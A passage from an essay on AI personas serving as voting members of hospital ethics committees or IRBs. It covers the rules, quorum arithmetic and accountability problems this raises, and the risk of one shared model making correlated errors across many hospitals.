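Before a persona could vote on a hospital ethics committee, the rules would have to allow it and an outside body would have to control the persona's prompt. The hospital would also need evidence that the persona votes the same way in repeated runs and doesn't share most of its mistakes with the other members. Even then, on a committee of five, its vote would decide the outcome only when the four people split two to two, so a member that can't be held responsible for the result would decide the hardest cases.

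Two persona members would be worse than one. An IRB of five can meet with three members present and approve a study with two votes. If both personas attend every meeting, they could approve a trial against the wishes of the only human present. A hospital could also require a majority of the human members, but then the personas could block a study and not approve one on their own. It could instead make a named person answer for each persona's vote, but that person would in effect have an extra vote or have to answer for a decision they didn't make.

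Giving a panel of personas sole authority is the riskiest use and is hard to justify. The people affected would have to accept the panel's authority and be able to appeal to someone who could overrule it, but a panel that can be overruled does not have sole authority. If a hundred hospitals bought the same five-persona panel, a single model might be behind all 500 named members, and one error in it could affect patients at every hospital. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, prefer many legitimate centres of oversight to "one institutional or moral chokepoint".
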